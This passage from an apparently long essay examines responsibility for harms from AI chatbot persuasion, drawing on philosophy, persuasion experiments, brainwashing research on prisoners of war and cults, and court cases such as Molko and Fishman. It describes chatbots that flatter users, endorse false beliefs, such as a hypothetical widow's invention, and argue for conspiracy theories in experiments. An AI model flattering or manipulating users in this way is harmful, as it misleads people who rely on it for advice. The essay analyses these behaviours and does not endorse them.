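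A court could instead award each claimant 17 percent of her loss, or divide the damages among companies by market share, but either would substantially change the usual rule. Neither would help the voter, who would have no loss to claim even if it were certain that the chatbot had changed her mind.

### Many hands and learning machines

Even when the public can show that a product did harm, it may be hard to say who in the company was at fault. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands. He was writing about governments, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. He proposed asking whether each official's conduct helped cause the result, and whether the official acted in ignorance or under compulsion. He thought it a mistake to blame whoever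 is at the top or everyone together instead.

At a hypothetical company, one team decides to train a model on users' approval, another notices in tests that the model has become more agreeable, and a manager who has seen only a summary of the tests releases it. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, think writers have been too quick to conclude that nobody is responsible in cases like this. In later work they distinguish a responsibility void, where no individual is responsible for the outcome, from fragmented responsibility, where different people are responsible for different features of it. The company looks like a case of fragmentation, because the training team chose a risky goal, the testers may have failed to press their warning, and the manager may have asked too few questions.

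For most legal purposes, though, a single company with one model is hardly a case of many hands. The corporation is one defendant and generally answers for what its employees do in their jobs, so an injured user doesn't have to find out which employee chose the training data. The company can also stop all the switches with one decision, which no Harmless Torturer can do, so it cannot say that its own conduct made no difference. Thompson's problem still matters for deciding which employees to dismiss or prosecute, but it doesn't prevent a court or regulator from holding the company responsible.

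People outside the company also contribute. Other firms build products on its model, and users who reward flattering answers with a thumbs-up may help to train the next version. Nefsky's *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm* discusses the philosopher Christopher Kutz's proposal that people share in an action when they intend to do their part in a joint project. Employees who build a chatbot meet that condition, but a user who clicks a thumbs-up does not. Kutz calls harm that arises without such a joint project unstructured. Nefsky also doubts that taking part is enough to make an act wrong. She asks why membership of a group should mean that a person ought not to have contributed, if the contribution could not have changed the result.

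Rival companies raise a harder problem, because a company that makes its chatbot less flattering may lose users to a competitor that doesn't, and those users may end up no better off. Parfit has a case for this too, in which two people shoot a third at the same moment and either shot would have killed him. Neither gunman made a difference, but both acted wrongly. Spiekermann adds that if 999 buttons are already stuck down, pressing the last one does no harm, but while other people can still choose whether to press theirs, each press might contribute to a difference that the victim can feel. AI companies watch and copy each other, so their choices are not fixed. Pointing to competitors is therefore a weak moral defence, though it is a fairly good argument for a rule that binds all the companies at once.

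Sometimes there may be nobody to hold responsible. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, imagine an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner has died. They compare it to a ship whose owner is out of reach. Maritime law lets a court seize the ship itself, and they suggest courts might similarly seize the agent's funds or software. Courts do not need this remedy for a commercial chatbot made and sold by a known company.

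The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a "responsibility gap" even when the maker is known. He reasoned that people are responsible for a machine when they can control it and predict what it will do. The maker loses this control when a machine changes its own rules through experience, and blaming the maker for conduct that nobody could have foreseen would be unjust. Hilbert's example of the die, in the previous section, is one answer, because a maker can foresee a kind of harm without foreseeing the particular instance.

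That answer is stronger for large numbers of conversations. No engineer can predict what a chatbot will tell Ruth on a given evening. But a company that has tested a version on a hundred thousand conversations can predict fairly accurately how often it will endorse a false belief in the next hundred million, as long as the test conversations resemble the real ones. So Matthias's gap is much narrower for a population than for a single reply. This is one of the best reasons to give companies duties at the population level, where they have the most knowledge and control.

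### Influence without a plan to mislead

A newspaper editorial can also shift the opinions of a million people by one point, and few would call that an injury to the public. Defenders of the population view therefore have to explain what is wrong with the AI's influence itself. Their explanation cannot depend on lies or plots, since training can produce a flattering chatbot without either.

Michael Klenk, a philosopher of technology, argued in a 2022 article that manipulation is sometimes hidden but always careless. He meant that a manipulator chooses a method because it has the desired effect on someone, without caring whether it helps that person see the reasons for or against. A salesman who uses whichever line sells the most cars is an example. Some of his lines may be true and even helpful, but he would drop them if a false one sold better. He doesn't plan to mislead anyone, but he doesn't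 care whether his customers have good reasons to buy.

A developer who trains a model mainly on users' approval is in much the same position as the salesman. The model agrees with users whether they are right or wrong, because raters liked agreement in both cases. Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as deliberately getting around a person's capacity to reason, so this flattery would not count unless somebody meant it to do that. It would count under Klenk's account if someone at the company aimed to influence users, for instance by making them come back more often.

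The obvious objection to Klenk's definition is that it covers too much. It would also apply to politicians who choose slogans because they poll well, and to waiters, whose compliments may be meant mainly to earn tips. One can reply that indifference matters more when the listener relies on the speaker for advice, as chatbot users often do. But this reply makes reliance part of the explanation, so Klenk's definition is not enough on its own.

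His idea does have a practical advantage, because outsiders can test for indifference without knowing what anyone was thinking. They can have one scripted user defend a true claim and another defend a false one with equal confidence, then compare how often the model agrees. If it agrees equally often with both, its agreement does not depend on the evidence.

### Liability for the past and responsibility for a structure

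The political philosopher Iris Marion Young thought that some harms have no wrongdoer to sue. In *Responsibility for Justice*, published posthumously in 2011, she describes Sandy, a single mother who has to leave her flat because a developer has bought the building. Sandy finds little she can afford near her job, spends her savings on a car so she can live farther away, and then cannot pay a new landlord's deposit. She and her children may become homeless, though the developer, the landlords and the letting agents have all followed the law and the ordinary rules of their business.

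Young contrasts two models of responsibility. Under the liability model, whoever committed a past harmful act is responsible for it, and usually nobody else is. Under her "social connection" model, everyone whose ordinary actions help keep an unjust structure going shares a responsibility to change it. This responsibility is forward-looking and carries no blame, and people must act together to meet it. How much each person should do depends on their power, how much they benefit from the structure, their interest in changing it, and their ability to organise with others.

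A good deal of the chatbot problem fits this description. Lonely people want company and prefer agreement, companies compete for their attention, and investors reward growth in use. A company that only matched its rivals might have broken no rule. But if a company saw in its own tests that a chatbot was feeding delusions and released it anyway, Young's model is the wrong one to use, because she never meant it to replace liability where an identifiable party has done wrong.

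Martha Nussbaum made the most damaging criticism of Young in the foreword to the same book. She objected that if responsibility always looks forward and never turns into blame, people who ignore their duties year after year are never at fault. AI companies could then declare that everyone shares responsibility for healthy conversation, publish some principles and change nothing, without being blamed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* describes the opposite worry, that blaming a whole group is unjust to members who did not directly cause the harm.

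Both problems become manageable if the duties are specific and fall on whoever has the power to carry them out. Suppose a law requires any company with more than ten million users to measure, before each release, how often its model endorses false beliefs, and to publish the result. This duty is meant to prevent future harm, and it applies whether or not anyone has been harmed already. If a company skips the test, its failure is a past act by an identifiable party, and a regulator can fine the company without proving that the model hurt anybody.

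Users' duties need to be looser than companies' duties. Nefsky, in *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, compares Ms. Lavish, who drives her large car for fun on most Sundays, with Ms. Green, who makes a rare trip to the woods. If one of Lavish's drives produces the same emissions and pleasure as Green's trip, anyone who condemns that drive for its expected harm must also condemn Green's trip. Nefsky takes this as a reason to look for obligations that leave people some choice about when and how to do their part. A user who sometimes enjoys a flattering answer has probably done nothing wrong, but a company that designs for flattery in every conversation doesn't have a similar excuse.

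The population view is harder to apply to opinions than to breakdowns. Almost everyone agrees that fewer breakdowns would be better, but a regulator who ordered a company to reverse a one-point shift in support for a policy would have to decide how much support the policy ought to have. Few people would trust a government with that power. A rule based on Klenk's idea of indifference would partly avoid this problem, because a regulator would not need to decide which policy is right to check whether a model agrees with people regardless of the evidence. But the rule would not cover a chatbot that moved a million votes with accurate facts and sound arguments that all favored one side.

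## The view that the danger is overstated and listeners answer for their own beliefs

Sceptics argue that a chatbot harms nobody if it wins a million votes with accurate facts and sound arguments, because the voters changed their minds for reasons they found good, as people do after talking to a neighbour. They add that such a chatbot is unlikely to exist, because changing minds outside a laboratory is very hard. Either claim would clear the company of responsibility in many cases, since failed persuasion leaves no harm to answer for, and listeners who are persuaded by reasons are responsible for accepting them.

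### How people check what they hear

Hugo Mercier, a French cognitive scientist, makes the empirical case in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). He argues that if listeners had routinely lost by listening, they would have stopped, and human communication would have died out. He concludes that evolution gave people "open vigilance", a set of checks on what others tell them. People reject a message that clashes with what they already believe unless it comes with a good argument or from someone they trust. Their trust depends on whether the speaker probably knows the subject, means them well and will suffer for being wrong. When Mercier appeared on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, the host summarized his view that people are, if anything, much too hard to influence.

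Nazi radio is one of Mercier's examples. Economists who compared German districts with good and bad reception found that the broadcasts increased anti-Semitic acts where anti-Semitism had a long history and reduced them where it did not. Mercier also thinks that many false beliefs have little effect on how people behave. In 2016 a rumour spread that a pizza restaurant in Washington was holding children captive. One man went there with a rifle, but other believers left one-star reviews, a weak response for people who think children are in danger.

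Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* accepts that people are less gullible than they are reputed to be, but doubts that their vigilance makes deception rare or unsuccessful. In Mercier's account, listeners most resist messages that clash with their beliefs, so vigilance gives them little protection against a speaker, such as a chatbot, that agrees with them. Ruth, the widow with the notebooks, wanted to hear that her husband had invented something. *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* (2026) proposes, so far only as a hypothesis, that the training that makes chatbots useful may also give them features that get past this vigilance without any inaccuracy or intent to deceive.

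Some experimental evidence is consistent with this. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”*, gave 3,132 people difficult questions designed so that the AI's advice was wrong. Participants could always decline to answer, but those with access to the advice almost never did, whether they had asked for it or it appeared on the screen unrequested. They answered correctly about a third as often as people without AI, and were nearly twice as confident. When the researchers rewarded correct answers and penalised wrong ones, participants relied on the advice less and declined more often, though still far less often than people without AI.

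Mercier could point out that people became more careful once mistakes had consequences for them. The participants also probably had no strong opinion for the advice to contradict, as they would have had about abortion or immigration. His account seems right about political beliefs people already hold, but it seems much less reassuring when a chatbot offers them a view on a question they have no opinion about.

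### Earlier alarms and the shortage of attention

In 1957 the market researcher James Vicary announced that he had raised a cinema's sales of Coca-Cola and popcorn by flashing messages on the screen too briefly for anyone to notice. The news caused public alarm about hidden persuasion, but Vicary later admitted that he had made up the result. Simon, in *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*, tells a similar story about Cambridge Analytica, the data firm that supposedly used microtargeting to swing the American election and the Brexit referendum in 2016. Later research largely debunked the claims about microtargeting, but Simon thinks the myth has carried over to AI.

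Deepfakes, realistic AI-made recordings of things that never happened, also caused alarm. Kotran (2026), in *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?*, admits writing one of the gloomier predictions about them. Campaigns in the 2026 midterm elections spent at least $137 million on AI-generated advertisements, but by late October Harvard's Ash Center had found no standout case of a deepfake significantly misleading a group of voters.

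A series of false alarms is a good reason to demand evidence for the next one, but chatbots, unlike Vicary's cinema screen, can answer questions. Felix Simon, who studies AI and news at Oxford, accepts this difference. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026), he agrees that chatbots change minds in experiments but calls this the easy part. He considers it harder to get someone's attention, and harder still to shift a view that the person already holds. Experimenters pay people to argue with a chatbot, while a campaign has to find voters who will do it unpaid.

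Simon cites an estimate by the political scientist Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, including the cost of reaching people, a campaign pays $48 to $75 for each voter it persuades with a language model, compared with $100 by traditional methods. That saving is useful to campaigns, but much smaller than the low cost of generating the text would suggest. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, for the research group Forethought, judges that AI now beats professional persuaders in experiments but probably not in the real world. Linch also warns that researchers understand AI's persuasive abilities much less well than its abilities in mathematics or cybersecurity.

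The argument about attention is strongest for elections, where a campaign has to interrupt people. The eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, in which hidden arguments barely moved opinion, supports it. The argument is weaker for advice about health, money or family, because a chatbot company already has the attention of users who come back every evening to ask what they should do.

### Reasons that the listener has weighed

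T. M. Scanlon gave the classic statement of the moral half of this view in *A Theory of Freedom of Expression* (1972). Under his principle, which he named after John Stuart Mill, two kinds of harm can't be used to justify legal restrictions on speech. One is coming to hold a false belief because of what someone said. The other is harm that listeners go on to do, if the speech contributed only by leading them to think the act was worth doing.

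Scanlon's example of speech a government may restrict is an inventor handing out a simple recipe for nerve gas, which gives people a means of killing they did not have. A speaker who merely convinces others that killing is justified gives them reasons, and whoever acts on those reasons has judged them sufficient. The Minnesota Supreme Court made almost the same distinction when it upheld the ban on assisting suicide and struck down the ban on encouraging it.

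The principle assumes that citizens could not accept a government's authority and still regard themselves as "sovereign in deciding what to believe" if that government chose their beliefs. It protects the listener's judgement, so it could cover a chatbot that has no rights of its own. This matters because a federal judge in Florida declined in 2025, early in a lawsuit, to hold that a chatbot's output is speech.

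Scanlon retreated from the principle in *Freedom of Expression and Categories of Expression* (1979). Applied strictly, it would rule out laws against deceptive advertising, because those laws are meant to keep people from acting on false beliefs. He came to treat autonomy as one interest to weigh against others. Listeners want access to arguments, but they also need a good environment for forming their beliefs and desires, which unrestricted speech can spoil. This later position would allow regulation of a chatbot that agrees with everyone, even if it never tells an outright lie.

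David Strauss, a law professor at the University of Chicago, defended a narrower principle in *Persuasion, Autonomy, and Freedom of Expression* (1991). He argued that a government may not suppress speech on the ground that it will persuade people to do something harmful. By persuasion he meant a process that appeals to reason. Strauss does not extend this protection to lies, because a liar controls what a listener does by corrupting the information she reasons with, much as a government does when it hides true information from citizens to control their conduct. His principle clearly protects a chatbot that wins votes with accurate facts, but it does not clearly protect flattery, which may work by making the user feel exceptional.

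American constitutional law protects even the advocacy of crime. In 1964 Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader in Ohio, said at a rally filmed for television that there might have to be some "revengeance" against the government. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). Under its test, a state may punish someone for advocating force or lawbreaking only if the speaker aims to produce imminent lawless action and the speech is likely to produce it.

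Ruth's chatbot would pass this test easily, because applying for a patent is legal, her losses took months, and nobody intended them. But the imminence requirement makes more sense for a rally than for a private adviser. A speech becomes less dangerous once the crowd goes home, because people have time to calm down and hear the other side. Ruth talked privately with the chatbot for six months, and its influence grew over that time because it supplied much of what she heard.

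### When an influenced person stops being responsible

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argue in *Responsibility and Control* (1998) that responsibility for an action depends on the process that produced it, which they call its mechanism. The mechanism must be the person's own and moderately responsive to reasons.

To be moderately responsive, a person must recognise reasons, some of them moral, in a pattern that others can understand. In at least one possible situation where the person has sufficient reason to act differently, the same mechanism must also lead them to act differently for that reason. Fischer and Ravizza require only one such situation because people who ignore good reasons out of weakness are still responsible. A mechanism becomes a person's own when they learn, from suitable evidence, to see themselves as an agent whose choices have effects and who can fairly be praised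 or blamed for them.

In her second month, Ruth might have stopped if an engineer had shown her that the battery could not work. If so, she was still responding to reasons and shares responsibility for the money she spent. If by the fifth month she would have dismissed any evidence as envy or ignorance, she probably no longer met this condition for responsibility.

Derk Pereboom argues that conditions of this kind are never enough. In *Living Without Free Will* (2001) he tells four versions of a story in which a man called Plum kills a woman called White for his own advantage:

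- neuroscientists directly control Plum's states of mind as he reasons;
- neuroscientists programmed him at the start of his life to reason selfishly;
- his family and community trained him rigorously to reason that way;
- he grew up normally, in a world where earlier causes determine everything that happens.

In every version, Plum acts on his own desires and would respond to some reasons. Pereboom thinks that Plum clearly does not deserve blame when neuroscientists control him, and finds no difference between successive versions that could make him deserve it. He concludes that nobody deserves blame in a world where earlier causes determine everything. Michael McKenna reverses the argument, replying that if an ordinary Plum can be responsible, and no version differs in a way that matters, then a manipulated Plum can be responsible too. Others say that a mechanism installed by neuroscientists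 is not Plum's own.

Sceptics about AI persuasion also need to infer that the company is innocent because the listener is responsible, and neither theory supports that inference. Someone who talks a sane friend into a robbery is guilty along with the friend. Pereboom denies that either manipulators or their victims deserve blame, but he keeps a forward-looking kind of responsibility that aims to protect people and prevent the harm from happening again. A company could have duties of that kind whatever its users deserve.

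### What a strict rule could cost

Prohibiting chatbots from changing people's minds would also stop them from correcting false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked believers to describe a conspiracy theory in their own words and give the evidence for it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then answered that evidence in a three-round conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 percent on average, and the effect had not faded two months later. Across nine trials in the AI Trials Observatory, a running review of randomised trials released in November 2026, conspiracy belief fell by an average of 0.45 standard deviations, according to Velez and colleagues, which is a large drop for beliefs that people supposedly refuse to give up.

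Researchers have found similar effects for politically charged beliefs. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) studied 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. Conversations tailored to each person's claim reduced confidence in it more than simply stating that it was wrong, and confidence fell most among the firmest believers. Tailoring the arguments to people's values made no significant difference. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, from the ADL, an American organisation against antisemitism, reports that fact-based conversations durably weakened such beliefs and made participants more favourable towards Jews.

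The same technique can also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), researchers instructed GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, to argue for or against a theory with people who were unsure about it. The model raised belief when arguing for the theory about as much as it lowered belief when arguing against it. A later conversation that corrected the claims undid the increase, and telling the model to use only accurate information made it much less able to promote the theories. A rule requiring accuracy would therefore give up far less of the benefit of AI persuasion than a rule against persuasion.

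Accuracy is not a complete safeguard, since a speaker can mislead by carefully selecting true facts. In *Language models are persuasive*, Stafford considers a future in which each political side gathers facts for its models and invents the ones it can't find. He expects some such corruption but doubts that facts will lose all their value.

If sceptics discount the harms found in experiments because paid participants make them look larger, however, they must discount the benefits too. Outside a study, people who believe a conspiracy theory may be no more willing than voters to argue with a chatbot at length. A strict rule is more certain to reduce access to ordinary advice. A company that had to pay for every bad decision its users made would probably stop its chatbot from discussing medication, debt or divorce in any detail, and people with nobody else to ask would lose most.

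### Listeners who do not know, or cannot weigh

Scanlon and Strauss defend a listener who weighs a speaker's reasons. This is easiest when she knows that someone is trying to persuade her, because she can then ask who benefits and look for the other side. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, people rated how likely it was that the chatbot was trying to persuade them. Their ratings were 1.55 standard deviations higher after an openly persuasive conversation than after a neutral one. Eight weeks of hidden arguments raised the ratings by only 0.13 standard deviations.

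Telling users that they are talking to a machine may not solve this. *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study in which such conversations reduced false beliefs whether participants thought they were talking to an AI or a person. That is good if the arguments are sound, but it suggests that an "AI" label does little to make people more cautious. Users would need to know what the company has told the model to achieve.

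Hidden political persuasion is therefore the easiest kind to condemn. Its weak effect in that experiment is somewhat reassuring about elections. But it is little evidence about flattery, because the hidden arguments opposed what each person already thought, and a flattering chatbot agrees with it.

The moral principles never fitted children well. Mill limited his defence of liberty to people "in the maturity of their faculties", and Scanlon allowed exceptions for people with a diminished capacity to deliberate. American courts have not always made such exceptions. In 1987 a federal appeals court threw out a verdict against *Hustler* magazine over the death of a fourteen-year-old boy who had copied a dangerous practice from one of its articles. The court held that the article did not amount to incitement.

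An adult in crisis may lose the ability to weigh reasons one night and regain it by morning. The company cannot detect this from the user's age or a notice accepted at sign-up, but it may be able to from the user's messages. How far words alone can weaken this ability in a healthy adult is a factual question, which psychiatrists first studied closely in prisoners who came home from China and Korea in the 1950s.

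## Can influence overpower a person's judgement? Research on prisoners and cults

When the Korean War ended in 1953, Americans wanted to know why some of their captured soldiers had signed peace petitions, praised China on the radio or confessed to germ warfare. The journalist Edward Hunter had introduced the word "brainwashing" into English in 1950, and many people imagined a scientific technique that nobody could resist. Researchers who interviewed the returning prisoners found older, cruder methods that were effective at making people obey but not at changing their beliefs.

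### Obedience without belief

Biderman, in *Communist Attempts to Elicit False Confessions from Air Force Prisoners of War* (1957), drew on long interviews with the 235 airmen whom China returned. About half had experienced attempts to make them confess to things they had not done. He sorted what their captors did to gain compliance into eight methods:

| Method | Example | Likely effect on the prisoner |
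|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Solitary confinement | He loses other people's support and comes to depend on the interrogator |
| Monopolising perception | Darkness, or a bare cell | He can think of little except his predicament |
| Exhaustion | Hunger, lost sleep, endless questioning | He has less strength to resist |
| Threats | Death, or never going home | He becomes anxious and despairs |
| Occasional indulgences | Small favours and promises | He has a reason to comply and cannot get used to hardship |
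| Showing total power | Taking his cooperation for granted | Resistance seems futile |
| Degradation | Filth, insults, no privacy | Resisting seems to cost more self-respect than giving in |
| Trivial demands | Minute rules, forced writing | He gets into the habit of complying |

In 2002, American military trainers at Guantánamo Bay based an interrogation class on this chart, although Biderman had compiled it from attempts to obtain false confessions.

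He deliberately left physical torture off the list. Captors seldom used beatings in a systematic attempt to get a confession, and the attempts that included them were particularly likely to fail. Making a man stand at attention worked better. One prisoner stood day and night for a week with only brief rests. Unlike a beating, standing made his own body the source of the pain, so he was fighting himself. As long as he stayed on his feet, he was also showing that he believed his captors could do something worse.

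Even a compliant prisoner had to learn what to confess. The interrogators wanted him to invent detailed crimes, describe them as part of a political conspiracy, repent, and thank his captors for his new convictions. They seldom told him this outright, and some men failed to confess simply because they could not work out what the interrogator wanted. Only a few airmen went through the whole procedure, and none fully became the "repentant criminal" the Chinese had in mind. Total silence was also rare under prolonged pressure. Most men did something in between, such as writing a confession full of obvious contradictions or refusing to sign one they had written.

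The social psychologist Edgar Schein found the same gap between behaviour and belief among prisoners of war generally. In *Brainwashing* (1960), he wrote that estimates of how many captured Americans collaborated at least once ranged from 10 to 70 percent, depending on what counted as collaboration, but that virtually none converted to Communism. Twenty-one Americans refused to go home, while more than 4,400 returned, and some of the twenty-one had reason to fear punishment for collaborating. The captors controlled the prisoners' food, medicine and letters, in camps where over 40 percent of the prisoners died within six months. Such control converted so few people that the idea of an irresistible technique is hard to defend.

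### The group cell

China's prisons for civilians came closer to changing minds. The authorities arrested several hundred Western missionaries, business people and professionals. Schein estimates that perhaps fifty at most went through the full process of thought reform, the Chinese programme for remaking people's political attitudes. He later divided this process into three stages, adapted from the psychologist Kurt Lewin.

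In the first stage, unfreezing, the prison broke down a prisoner's strength, his ties to other people and his opinion of himself. Guards put him in a cell with Chinese prisoners who were further along in their reform and could advance only if he did. These cellmates accused him day and night for weeks or months, and treated even taking up too much room while asleep as evidence of bourgeois selfishness.

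In the second stage, changing, he began to see his cellmates as sincere people and to judge himself by their standards. He reinterpreted what he had really done and, unlike the airmen, did not have to invent anything. He came to see a harmless letter about a trip through farmland as economic intelligence for the enemy. Once he confessed in these terms, his cellmates befriended him, which ended his terrible loneliness.

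The third stage, refreezing, is about whether the new attitudes last. Schein thought they would last only if they fitted the prisoner's other values and people at home supported them. Several Americans who left prison defending their captors later wondered how they could have believed any of it. Others wavered, and a few never stopped believing they were guilty.

The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed twenty-five Westerners and fifteen Chinese who had been through thought reform. In *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961), he described eight features of the surroundings that produced it:

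- **milieu control:** the group decides what members hear and whom they talk to;
- **mystical manipulation:** leaders stage events that appear spontaneous or destined;
- **demand for purity:** members must strive for a perfection that nobody can reach;
- **cult of confession:** members have to reveal their private thoughts and faults;
- **sacred science:** nobody may question the doctrine, which supposedly has the certainty of science;
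- **loaded language:** stock phrases put an end to difficult discussions;
- **doctrine over person:** if a member's experience contradicts the doctrine, the experience must be wrong;
- **dispensing of existence:** the group decides whose life has value.

Lifton and Schein's work is good evidence of how a person's convictions can give way, but not of how often this happens. They had no comparison group, and they learned most from the people whom the prisons had affected most.

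### From prisons to cults

In the 1970s, parents used this research to explain why their children had joined new religious movements. Margaret Singer, a clinical psychologist who had worked with Schein on studies of returning prisoners, argued that a group could overpower someone's will without locks or violence. In *Cults in Our Midst* (1995), she wrote that such a group keeps recruits unaware that it is changing them, controls their time, makes them feel powerless, discourages their old behaviour, rewards the new, and allows no criticism of its ideas.

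In 1983 the American Psychological Association asked Singer to chair a task force on deceptive and indirect persuasion. The task force concluded that cults had seriously harmed thousands of people with such techniques. In May 1987 one of the association's boards rejected its report for lacking "scientific rigor" and even-handedness, and an outside reviewer added that the word "brainwashing" explained nothing. But the board did not find the theory false, and wrote that it lacked enough information to take a position. Singer and the sociologist Richard Ofshe sued the association in 1992 and lost.

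Meanwhile, the sociologist Eileen Barker had been collecting data on the Unification Church, whose members outsiders called Moonies. Most accounts of the church came from angry former members and worried parents. Barker (2011) recalls that she insisted on independent funding and on a complete list of the church's British members, from which she could choose interviewees at random. The interviews usually lasted eight hours or more. She also gave questionnaires to members and comparison groups, and lived in the church's centres for days or weeks at a time.

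About a thousand people in Eileen Barker's 1979 sample attended the Unification Church's overnight workshops. Members never left guests alone and constantly complimented them; in Liverpool, someone told Barker that she had a beautiful nose. In its review of her book, The Spectator (1984) reported that only 10 percent of those who came to a two-day workshop joined for more than a week, and that 4 percent were full-time members two years later. Another account says 8 percent joined for more than a week. By either figure, a technique that was supposed to overpower people's judgement failed to make at least nine in ten guests join for more than a week.

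Psychologists who worked with former cult members thought that 4 percent was remarkably high. They pointed out that only about 1 percent of the audience came forward at the evangelist Billy Graham's rallies, and that those people then went home to their families and jobs. The comparison is not quite fair, because someone who agrees to spend a weekend with a group is already more interested than most of a stadium audience. But they were right that a low rate can still matter. Barker's figures are too low for a method that works on almost anyone, but a method that works on a susceptible few could produce them.

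Benjamin Zablocki, a sociologist at Rutgers University, replied that the argument about workshops was irrelevant, because brainwashing is a way to keep members, not to recruit them. His theory includes no predictions about recruitment (Zablocki, 2005). He assumes that charismatic groups attract people easily enough, and tries to explain how some of them become "deployable agents", who go on obeying when nobody is watching. In his account, a member learns to accept whatever the leader currently teaches, and becomes so attached to the group that the thought of losing it causes panic. Obeying then seems better than leaving, even when the group demands something terrible.

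Zablocki uses "exit cost" to mean how hard leaving feels to a member, and suggests measuring it by the bribe needed to overcome it. Someone who would leave for $1,000 has a lower exit cost than someone who would refuse anything under $1 million. His theory doesn't require anyone to lose their free will, a claim he considers untestable. It predicts that a group will use brainwashing when doing so takes fewer resources than the monitoring it makes unnecessary. His earlier article, *Exit Cost Analysis* (1998), treats brainwashing as one of several things that make a religious community hard to leave.

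Zablocki's theory is better than Singer's because observers could in principle prove it wrong. But Barker's figures are evidence against it too. At least half of the people who joined for more than a week had left within two years, so most of them cannot have found it very hard to leave. Zablocki could answer that a group brainwashes only some of its members. Even when members do find it hard to leave, that doesn't show that anyone did anything wrong, since most parents would refuse a million dollars to leave their children. A convincing test would have to measure the same members before and after the process, and compare them with members who never went through it.

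### The theory in court

Patricia Hearst, the granddaughter of a newspaper magnate, was nineteen when the Symbionese Liberation Army, a small armed far-left group, kidnapped her in February 1974. Her captors kept her blindfolded in a closet for weeks. In April she helped them rob a bank in San Francisco. A month later, while she was alone in a van and could have driven away, she fired a gun at a shop to help two of her captors escape. At her trial in 1976, her lawyer compared her to the prisoners in Korea, and Lifton was among the psychiatrists who testified for her, but the jury convicted her. President Carter later shortened her sentence, and President Clinton pardoned her.

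Hearst had endured more isolation and fear than almost any cult member, and the jury still held her responsible. But she was using coercive persuasion to excuse a crime, whereas a person who sues the group that influenced them is asking the court to hold the group liable.

David Molko, a twenty-seven-year-old law graduate, was waiting for a bus in San Francisco in January 1979 when two strangers invited him to dinner. He asked whether they had a religious connection and they said no, although they belonged to the Unification Church. That night he agreed to visit the group's farm, where lectures, exercises and discussions filled the day and a member accompanied him even to the bathroom. He asked about religion again and got the same answer. On the twelfth day, someone told him the truth. He stayed, gave the church $6,000 and became a member. Deprogrammers working for his parents later abducted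 him and, in three days, persuaded him to leave the church. Tracy Leal, nineteen, had a similar experience and did not learn who her hosts were for twenty-two days.

In *Molko v. Holy Spirit Assn* (1988), two recruits, Molko and Leal, sued a church over how it had recruited them. The church conceded for the sake of argument that its recruiters had lied, but argued that the lie had not caused the two to join, because both had learned the truth before they formally did so. They replied that by then the lie had made them incapable of refusing. The Supreme Court of California allowed their claims for fraud and emotional distress to go to trial, along with Molko's claim for the return of his money. It rejected Leal's claim of false imprisonment, because nobody had physically restrained her and threats of divine punishment are protected religious speech.

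The lie was essential to this result because it let the judges avoid ruling on the church's beliefs. A court can decide whether someone gave a false answer about who they were without deciding whether their religion is true. The lie also affected consent, because Molko thought he was going to relax in the country, whereas a novice who enters a monastery knows roughly what pressure to expect. The vote was six to one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Church Can Be Sued on Recruiting*. Anderson, dissenting in *Leal v. Holy Spirit Ass'n for Unification of World Christianity*, regarded what followed the lie as religious persuasion and thought that liability for it would violate religious freedom. The majority left a jury to decide whether the church had brainwashed anyone, but the parties settled before any jury did.

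Two years later, a federal judge refused to let a jury hear the theory of thought reform. Steven Fishman faced eleven counts of mail fraud for obtaining settlement money from shareholder lawsuits by deception. He pleaded insanity and blamed the influence of the Church of Scientology, with Singer and Ofshe as his experts. Federal courts then admitted a scientific theory only if specialists generally accepted it. In *United States v. Fishman* (1990), the United States District Court, N.D. California, found that thought reform did not meet this standard, relying partly on the American Psychological Association's rejection of Singer's report, which the court dated to October 1988. The court allowed Singer to describe Fishman's state of mind, but not to attribute it to thought reform.

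Judge Lowell Jensen explained the difficulty by comparing a mugger with a beggar. Almost everyone gives money to a man with a knife, so we can reasonably infer that the knife coerced them. Some people give to a harmless beggar and others don't, and specialists had no agreed way of telling whether he had overpowered the will of those who gave. Jensen found only that the experts disagreed. He did not say that coercive persuasion requires violence, and he rejected the government's claim that Lifton and Schein had thought so. An experiment that varied the beggar's approach at random could show how many more people gave, but not whether they gave freely.

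French law has been more willing to let judges decide. Since 2001 it has been a crime to exploit the weakness of a person in a state of "psychological subjection" by leading them to do something that seriously harms them. The subjection must result from serious or repeated pressure, or from techniques likely to alter the person's judgement. The maximum sentence is three years in prison, or five for the leader of a group that aims to create such subjection. In 2004 a court in Nantes convicted the head of Néo-Phare, a small apocalyptic group, after one of his followers killed himself. A law of May 2024 also made it an offence to put or keep someone in that state if this badly damages their health or leads them to a seriously harmful act. Prosecutors therefore no longer have to prove that the offender went on to exploit the person's subjection. The maximum sentence for this new offence rises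 to five years if the offender acts online.

The French offence, unlike the English offence of coercive behaviour, does not require the two people to be partners or relatives. It does require intent, so it would probably not cover a chatbot whose flattery ruined a user if nobody had planned it. The phrase "techniques likely to alter judgement" also leaves Jensen's problem unsolved, because French judges still have to infer subjection from the pressure and the harm. They may do so too readily when they dislike the group.

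### What a group adds

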